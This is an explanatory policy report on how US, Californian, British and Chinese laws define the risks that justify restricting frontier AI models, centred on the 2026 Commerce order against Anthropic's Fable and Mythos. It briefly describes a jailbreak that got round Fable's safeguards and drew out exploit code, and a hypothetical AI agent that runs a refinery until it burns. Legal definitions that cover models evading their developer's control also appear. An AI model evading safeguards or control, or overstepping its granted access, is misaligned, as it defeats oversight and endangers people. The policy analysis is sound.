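# How laws define the public interest that justifies restricting access to powerful AI models

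## What a public-interest test decides

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Most people use them through the developer's app or programming interface. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. In 2026, both governments and companies kept some of these models from the public. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models in June, and that Anthropic had earlier limited its model Claude Mythos to selected users.

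Restricting access to a powerful AI model takes something useful away from many people for the sake of public safety. A public-interest test is the set of legal conditions that someone must meet before doing so. Lawmakers rarely write those conditions down in one place, so a reader has to collect them from definitions, grants of power and clauses on court review. One of the more complete examples is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that contains every part of a test. Representative Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, so it is not binding.

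### Ways to restrict access

An access restriction is any measure that blocks, delays or withdraws access to a model or its weights, or limits who can have it. The strictest is to block a model's release, a power that a draft Senate bill would give the federal government (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A milder measure is to delay release, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published GPT-2 in stages to give people time to study each version before the next. Developers can also limit access to vetted users, as OpenAI now does for some cybersecurity work.

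Other measures apply to a service that is already running. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The FRONTIER Act makes finer distinctions, since an order under it could cover all of a model's use or only certain persons, purposes or channels, and could depend on whether the developer has put a particular safeguard in place. An official could therefore close a model to the public but leave it open to hospital security teams.

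All of this assumes that the developer can still cut off access. A company that runs a model on its own computers can close an account, but developers that have published a model's weights "cannot rescind access to the weights", according to a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). A platform such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them can share copies elsewhere. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server from which anyone could remove it.

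Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. By default, it would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would not bind someone with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded the weights and works alone. A test that demands strong proof of danger therefore carries an extra risk for open weights, because by the time the proof arrives, it may be too late to restrict access.

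### Statutes, regulations, executive orders and bills

A test's force depends on the kind of document that contains it. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and agencies and courts must apply it until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025).

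A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a power that a statute gives it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the trade-off between the two. Agencies know the technology better and can revise a definition faster than a legislature can. A definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. Often a law combines them, with a general definition in the statute and technical detail in the regulation. (European usage can mislead here. The EU AI Act is formally a "regulation", but the European Parliament and the Council passed it, so in American terms it is much closer to a statute.)

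An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It doesn't need a vote in Congress, but it must use powers the president already has, and a later president can cancel it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting requirements on developers of powerful models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Officials may also act without any new legal text by applying an older power to a new situation. This is called executive practice, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic is an example.

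A bill has no legal force unless it is enacted, and a draft that nobody has introduced, such as the Senate text that Stan reported on, is even further from becoming law. Bills are still worth studying because they show what a statute could change. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

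### The parts of the test

Suppose a developer finishes a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes working code to exploit them. Hospitals want the model so that they can patch their systems, and criminals want it for attacks. Whether a government may restrict access to it depends on several separate choices in the law.

A public-interest test decides, among other things, which interests the law protects. Under an open-ended ground such as "national security", an official could cite almost any serious weakness in important software to justify restricting a model. The FRONTIER Act instead protects life, bodily safety and property, through its definition of "catastrophic risk". If a criminal used a model to publish a million patients' medical records and nobody died, a lawyer would have to argue that the leak did a billion dollars' worth of damage to "intangible property"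 to meet that definition.

The test also decides what kind of harm counts and how large it must be. The bill sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The single-incident condition matters a good deal for a model that finds software flaws. A thousand separate ransom attacks at $5 million each would cost $5 billion, but each would fall far below the threshold unless someone could show that they were all one incident.

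Whether a harm counts also depends on how the model contributes to it. The FRONTIER Act includes help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. SB 53 has almost the same definition but omits this item, and it counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. So if a criminal directs our model step by step, the attack could fall within the federal bill's definition and outside California's. Both texts also exclude information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. This exclusion means they count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools and information make possible. For example, a list of flaws from the model would not count if the flaws were already in a public database.

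How likely and how near a harm must be is harder to define. The FRONTIER Act requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no probability for either word. For an emergency order, the risk must also be imminent, which the bill defines as "present or impending". The case for such an order would be weak if ten testers were using a copy of the model on an isolated machine, but much stronger if thousands of people were using it and the makers of a hospital system had yet to issue a patch.

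The FRONTIER Act would count a model's benefits in audits but not in the test for suspending it. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, who would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The power to suspend a model depends instead on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Because the official "may" issue an order, they could consider hospitals that need the model for defence, but the required finding does not oblige them to.

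That official is the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need their agreement. An auditor who concludes that the danger is imminent has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary but cannot order anything. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The two departments have different expertise and constituencies, so they might well interpret the same evidence about our model differently. When a company limits access on its own initiative, it makes the decision itself, and RUSI questions whether anyone has published the criteria and whether those shut out have any recourse.

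The harm from a mistaken order depends on how long the order lasts and how soon it can be reviewed. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would lapse after 45 days at the latest. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and rule, and would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one existed, except on constitutional claims, so our developer might lose six weeks of business before a judge looked at the case. But the Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, which might well happen if software makers patched the flaws in a month.

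### Which models and which dangers

These questions arise only if the law applies to the model. The coverage threshold determines whether it does, and is easy to confuse with the definition of harm. Most coverage thresholds use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual American figure is 10^26 operations.

| Text | Status | Which models it covers |
|---|---|---|
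| EU AI Act | Law | General-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate others |
| SB 53 | California statute | Above 10^26 operations |
| FRONTIER Act | US House bill | Above 10^26 operations |
| SB 1047, final version | California bill, vetoed in 2024 | Until 2027, above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, plus some fine-tuned versions |
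| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Provisionally, above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |

Compute is useful for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and so knows early whether the law will apply, and because an outsider can check it. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes it as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations may be harmless. The number of covered models also grows with the industry, whether or not the danger does. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, cites estimates that only a handful of models had passed 10^26 by mid-2025 and that 239 will have done so by 2030.

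The opposite error, leaving out dangerous models, is more worrying. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, so a model trained with less compute than the threshold cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" in the bill's sense, however dangerous it is. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

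Neither text has a similar procedure for the harm definition. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review each year what counts as a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That review does not cover the harm definition's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and changing them would take a new statute.

### Three uses of a harm definition

A legal definition of dangerous harm can give a government power to restrict a model. It can also excuse companies or others from liability. In some cases, it may only define the harms covered by safety duties that don't restrict models.

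SB 53 is of the last kind. Large developers must publish a framework for how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute gives no official the power to block a release. Analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that an earlier version "simply requires developers to explain" whether and how they manage such risks. A developer that found and reported a catastrophic risk in its own model could still release it, unless its own framework ruled that out. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same words, but under that act they can lead to suspension, and a developer that disobeys faces penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

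A less familiar use of a public-interest test is to excuse conduct that might otherwise be unlawful. Companies that agree to withhold a model may need a defence under competition law, and a definition of the public interest could supply one. The closest proposal in Congress concerns sharing information rather than withholding models. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a bill record from the American Institute of Physics, describes this Senate proposal on how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act also has an excusing clause, but it applies to auditors. If a catastrophic risk comes about in a model that a licensed auditor assessed, the victims could not sue the auditor, except over death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct.

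Broadening such a definition, say from more than 50 casualties to more than 10, would affect each provision differently. Developers would have somewhat more to write about under SB 53. The Secretary could use the emergency power to suspend models in more situations. The auditors' clause would remove most of the right to sue the auditor from people hurt in an incident with 20 casualties. Someone who wants strong protection from AI might welcome the broader wording in the emergency power but oppose it in the auditors' clause, and the FRONTIER Act uses one definition for both.

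Drafters still copy each other's definitions. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found wording reused wholesale across laws with very different goals, and warns that changing a few words can substantially alter a law's reach. The two texts on catastrophic risk show how. Under SB 53, a developer must report a theft of model weights, or a loss of control over a model, if it leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act lists the same two events without that condition. As *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, points out, most of the events that a developer must report need not have hurt anyone, but the power to act still requires the prospect of a very large harm. If our flaw-finding model escaped its test environment and did no damage, the developer would have to tell the Commerce Department, but the department could not suspend the model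 on that fact alone.

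## Broad grounds: national security and public interest left undefined

Laws allow restrictions on grounds of "national security" or "the public interest" but leave officials to decide what those terms cover. The FRONTIER Act bill would require an official to find a risk of a stated size before suspending a model. Officials needed no such finding in June 2026, when a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a 2018 export statute and a regulation about foreign military intelligence, neither of which sets a minimum size or likelihood of harm.

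### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before that order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which instructs federal agencies on AI and computer security. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), cites "new national security considerations" but does not define them. Its main measure is a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release.

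The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, determines which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Testing models directly should identify the dangerous ones more accurately than a compute threshold would. But because the test is secret, a developer can't work out in advance how its model will score. The order does let it ask the government whether a model in development is covered.

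A developer that takes part may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. HSF Kramer, a law firm, describes this as access before public release, but the public could wait longer, because the order does not limit the time between the partners' access and general release. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models, where appropriate, to defend their systems. Its drafters evidently saw benefits in access, but they did not require anyone to weigh those benefits against the risks before asking a company to wait.

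The executive order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves whatever authority statutes already give to departments. If export law allowed the Commerce Department to restrict a model, the order did not prevent it from doing so. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the danger.

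### What export controls are for

The statute behind the June 12 order is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before someone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Congress set out the Act's purposes in the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*. Officials are to use export controls only after full consideration of the economic impact, and "only to the extent necessary" for two aims. One is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US national security. The other is to significantly further US foreign policy. More specific purposes include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preventing the disruption of critical infrastructure, preserving American military superiority and promoting democracy.

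The purposes are so varied that an official could connect almost any frontier model to one of them. A model that finds unknown flaws in hospital software fits the critical infrastructure purpose fairly easily, and even a model good only at translation could help a foreign army's intelligence staff.

The policy statement does contain some limits. Congress said that controls one country imposes alone on items widely available abroad are generally less effective, which comes close to a marginal-risk condition. It also called for a "transparent, predictable, and timely" system. These limits are hard to enforce because another section of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from the general federal provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, which are the usual basis for suing an agency that ignored what Congress told it to consider. A challenger needs a narrower argument, such as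 that the official went beyond the statute altogether.

### How the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer and went only to partners Anthropic had selected for defensive work. Anthropic received Lutnick's order on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time.

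It took the form of an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for something. The letter takes effect without a public comment period, and other companies may never learn of it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors, to require licences for dealings with specific parties in China. A chipmaker that receives such a letter may lose some customers but can keep selling to the rest.

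Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from the 2018 statute and covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Under the U.S. Code, several agencies first identify such technologies together. They must consider whether other countries are developing them and how controls would affect American development, and they must let the public comment. The Commerce Department then controls the identified technologies, and it may begin by informing one person that a licence is required.

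On that reading, the statute has the department identify the technology before it sends the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. His comparison does not explain how the department satisfied the separate step of identifying the technology.

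The other power comes from a regulation and requires a specific finding. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) explains that the regulation is part of a set of rules the bureau issued to control, among other things, support for foreign military intelligence services. The text on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website allows an is-informed letter where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used in, or diverted to, a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in China, Russia, Venezuela or several other countries. The regulation defines the end use quite narrowly, as work on certain kinds of military equipment in support of a military intelligence organisation.

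"Unacceptable", however, has no definition. The official does not have to say how likely the harm is, how much damage it might do or by when it might happen, or compare the item with similar tools already available. If the company then applies for a licence, the bureau starts from a presumption of denial.

Lutnick's order went far beyond the listed countries, requiring Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. In export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone,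 including Americans. Mayer Brown saw a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported capabilities, but no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or use.

The order also stretched the meaning of "export". Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The government could reply that users can "distil" a model by training a copy on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. The regulations exclude a program's machine-readable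 code from deemed exports, even though a determined person can reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. Because the government lifted the controls a week later, a court may never settle the question.

### The reasons officials gave

Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick's letter justified the restrictions. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, says he gave no basis for why they were necessary. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, says he noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Both accounts are probably right, since Lutnick appears to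 have stated the finding that the regulation requires without giving the facts behind it. Harvard Law Review adds that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

The facts came out through other people. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon operable, and Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

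Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code.

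If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost no marginal risk, and a foreign intelligence service could have got the same help without Anthropic. This evidence would have been central under a law that counted only marginal risk, but the regulation that Lutnick cited did not require it to be considered. The statute's policy on items available abroad is relevant, but it is one of the limits that are hard to enforce.

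Anthropic's evidence has its own weaknesses, since the company ran the tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. Reproducing Amazon's examples also doesn't rule out that a skilled attacker could have got something worse out of Fable by the same method. Still, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government has not published. Anthropic reports that researchers from the same centre later tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with an emergency order over weak safeguards, though the researchers may have been judging the safeguards as a whole and the order may have been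 about one specific flaw.

Members of Congress also could not tell what standard the department had applied. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what facts supported the military-intelligence finding, whether other public models had the same capability, what the criteria were for lifting the restriction and who would decide. Two of the four, Obernolte and Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

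### How the order ended

Lutnick loosened the restriction in two steps. On June 26, he wrote that the Commerce Department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that certain organisations could use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". Fable stayed under the full restriction for four more days even though it had more safeguards than Mythos, presumably because the government knew who would be using Mythos.

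On June 30, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contained no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

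Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique Amazon found more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Some of these terms are easier to connect to the restriction's purpose than others. Better screening and reports of malicious activity would plausibly make Fable less useful to a foreign intelligence service. The commitment on future models is harder to connect to the finding, because nobody had determined that those models posed an unacceptable risk, and some of them did not exist yet. A restriction that began with military intelligence in a few countries led to a general arrangement between one company and the government over how the company releases its products. Officials could reasonably defend that arrangement as prudent, but the regulation offers no way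 to tell when a condition is too loosely related to the danger that justified it.

The same vagueness makes it hard to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Rozenshtein writes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable and approved its release, the Miami Herald reported. This doesn't prove retaliation, because Amazon's report was about Fable and not a competitor's model. But a published standard would have let outsiders check whether the department treated Anthropic as it would have treated any other company.

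### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over licensing

On the day that Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The government had requested the limit, and OpenAI told it who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements and argues that they amount to licensing in practice. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that about 100 organisations have approved access and that the criteria for choosing them remain unpublished.

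Neither OpenAI nor the government has cited a statute or written order behind the request, so there was no public-interest test to examine. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. According to S&P Global, Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know the bureau can restrict their models if they stay outside the voluntary process.

The administration says the review is voluntary, and the disclaimer in the executive order supports this. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, replies that a request is not voluntary when refusal could bring export controls. This seems to describe what happened in June accurately. It is less certain that the two cases amount to a system, since they are the only ones on public record and a small group of officials could have improvised both. In one respect,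 the arrangement is worse for companies than a licensing law would be, because a licence applicant normally knows what to submit and on what grounds officials can refuse.

The framework might settle the question, but the government has kept it secret. The executive order set an August 1 deadline for it, and the administration reportedly finished it early that month. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may read it or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

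### Undefined grounds in Britain and China

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 also leaves "national security" undefined. It lets ministers review and block deals that give someone control of a company or of assets such as software, algorithms and trade secrets. A licence to use an AI model's weights could fall within the Act, though Parliament did not design it for switching off a public chatbot. In July 2022, the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, on the ground that the technology could help to build defence or technological capabilities.

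The Act does define the procedure. Ministers must publish a statement of how they expect to use the power to call in deals. Once they call in a deal, they have 30 working days to decide, with a possible extension of 45 more, and any further extension needs the buyer's agreement. To block the deal, a minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that it creates a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the remedy necessary and proportionate. The government then publishes its reasons, leaving out sensitive details, and the parties have 28 days to ask a court for review. The court is unlikely to question a minister's judgment about what threatens the country, but it can check whether the minister followed these steps. Anthropic had no comparable steps to point to in June.

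China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, binding rules that took effect in August 2023, name the protection of national security and the public interest among their purposes. They define neither term, but they do list content that services must not generate, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the national image, promotion of terrorism, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Several of these items are as open-ended as the two undefined terms. For example, "damage to the national image" could cover an accurate answer about a famine.

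Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can order a provider to suspend its service if it commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. The rules do not apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company there could therefore build and use a powerful flaw-finding model internally without being subject to them, while a much weaker chatbot that discussed politics with the public would need an assessment. The American order, by contrast, concerned who could use a model's capabilities, regardless of the opinions in Fable's answers.

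### The case for breadth and the replies

The best argument for an open-ended ground is that legislators cannot list dangers they have not thought of. When Congress wrote the export statute in 2018, it could hardly have foreseen a chatbot that finds unknown flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. Numerical thresholds can also miss serious harms that the drafters did foresee. Suppose a foreign agency used a model to steal submarine plans. The theft might kill nobody and destroy no property, so it would be hard to fit into the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, but most people would call it a national security harm.

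Governments can also use broad powers quickly. Lutnick acted three days after Fable's release, whereas writing a regulation with public comment usually takes months, and by then a working jailbreak could have spread widely. Some of the evidence may also have to stay secret. A detailed account of how someone bypassed a safeguard would show others how to do it again, and developers would learn from a published test score how capable a model they could build without a review.

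Most of the critics accept much of this. De Mooy considers security review before release reasonable in principle and would keep some technical details classified. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. The critics object mainly to the lack of limits on how officials use the power.

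De Mooy takes a precedent for handling secrecy from export control. For decades, the rules on encryption and computer hardware set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keeping the test questions secret. A cyber capability is harder to express as a number than a key length is, so the published criteria would probably be a rough screen that sometimes caught harmless models, but developers would at least know whether to expect a review.

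De Mooy would also set a maximum period for review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. The need for speed is no argument against this. It justifies acting before a hearing, but by the second week officials have had time to write down their reasons and let someone else check them. For a company that disagrees, De Mooy wants a written explanation, with narrow redactions for security, and an appeal to another authority. The Center for American Progress would add access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to override a restriction. (Several bills now before Congress would supply some of these safeguards.)

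Other critics think the ground is too broad, however good the procedure. Every AI model has weaknesses that someone will eventually find, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now switch a model off each time a vulnerability surfaces, whoever reports it. Anthropic similarly warned in June that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. A deadline or an appeal would not fully answer this objection, because an appeal body applying the words "unacceptable risk" might well uphold every order.

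Breadth can also defeat the purpose of a restriction. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that the June order was meant to prevent cyberattacks but hurt the people who defend against them. Some of that damage came from the choice of remedy. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard process for judging the risks of frontier models and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. The remedy that ended the dispute, a classifier aimed at the reported technique, was much narrower than a worldwide ban. According to Sacks, officials had asked for a fix first and Anthropic refused. A rule requiring officials to try the narrower remedy and record the company's answer would have left evidence of which side was right.

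## How much harm counts, and whether benefits are weighed against it

Under the export rules, a Commerce Department official can find an "unacceptable risk" without estimating how many people a model might hurt. American legislators writing laws specifically for frontier models have mostly preferred numerical thresholds. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, set the pattern with its definition of "catastrophic risk". New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same definition, and the FRONTIER Act, the bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, stays close to it. Unlike the three state laws, the bill also includes a rule for weighing a model's benefits against its dangers.

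### The parts of the definition

The three state laws set the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act: either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. A serious injury counts as much as a death, so a chemical release that killed nobody but left 51 people with permanent lung damage would meet the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, omits injuries and sums up the threshold as "more than 50 deaths". None of the four definition sections explains "serious injury", so lawyers could argue over whether a week in hospital qualifies. The two figures can't be combined, so an attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not meet the threshold.

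The harm must also come from a single incident. In the FRONTIER Act, a comma before "arising from a single incident" makes it fairly clear that the phrase applies to casualties as well as property. SB 53 has no comma there, so someone could argue that only the property damage must come from one incident. That argument would probably fail, because the same phrase introduces the list of dangerous things a model might do, and it would be odd for that list to apply to property damage but not to deaths.

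These laws also cover harms that have not happened, provided the risk of them is "foreseeable and material". "Foreseeable" presumably excludes dangers that nobody could have predicted at the time, and "material" excludes trivial ones. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic is hardly trivial, while the same chance of 60 broken legs might be. American securities law judges whether an uncertain event is material by considering its probability and size together. A court could read these laws the same way, though their definitions don't require it.

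The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. Because the list includes storage, a model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone releases it, for example if thieves could easily copy its weights. The words "materially contribute" also set how responsible the developer must be when a criminal does the actual damage. The first version of New York's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, required a much stronger link between the developer and the harm. If a person used a model to make a nerve agent, the harm would count only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor", the misuse was foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026)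 notes that California's law and New York's revised one have neither the "substantial factor" nor the "probable consequence" condition. A developer can therefore no longer avoid the definition by showing that the criminal's conduct was improbable, as long as the risk was foreseeable and material.

Finally, the model must do one of three listed things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. This list could leave out some serious harms. If an AI agent with legitimate control of a refinery ran the equipment until the refinery burned down, destroying $2 billion of plant but hurting nobody, the fire might not count unless the agent had also escaped its operator's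 control. Arson and sabotage are not among the four crimes, and "cyberattack" is a strained word for a system misusing access that its owner gave it.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military strike planned with a frontier model would not be a catastrophic risk however many people it killed. Harm from a model combined with other software is excluded too if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The committee lists the exclusion for federal activity, and another for lost equity value, among the changes the bill's sponsors made to address opponents' concerns.

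Under the equity exclusion, if an attack on a payments company cost $300 million to repair and reduced the value of its shares by $8 billion, only the $300 million would count. This seems right, because share prices can fall on a rumour and recover within a week. It is less clear whether ordinary lost income counts. A three-day outage might cost shops $3 billion in sales but damage almost no property. New York's first version referred to "damages to rights in money or property", which a court could more easily have stretched to cover those sales.

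### Which of these laws can stop a release

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The developer would have judged that risk first, and the Attorney General could have sued if it judged badly.

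"Critical harm" was looser than "catastrophic risk" in most respects. It required either "mass casualties", with no number given, or $500 million in damage. Damage from a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure could be added together. If an AI acted with limited oversight, almost any serious crime it committed could qualify, so the refinery fire would have counted. The definition also included "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, which covered dangers the drafters had not thought of. The bill adjusted its dollar figures for inflation every year. SB 53's definition does not adjust its $1 billion figure, so after ten years of 3% inflation it would be worth about $740 million in today's money, and somewhat smaller disasters would count.

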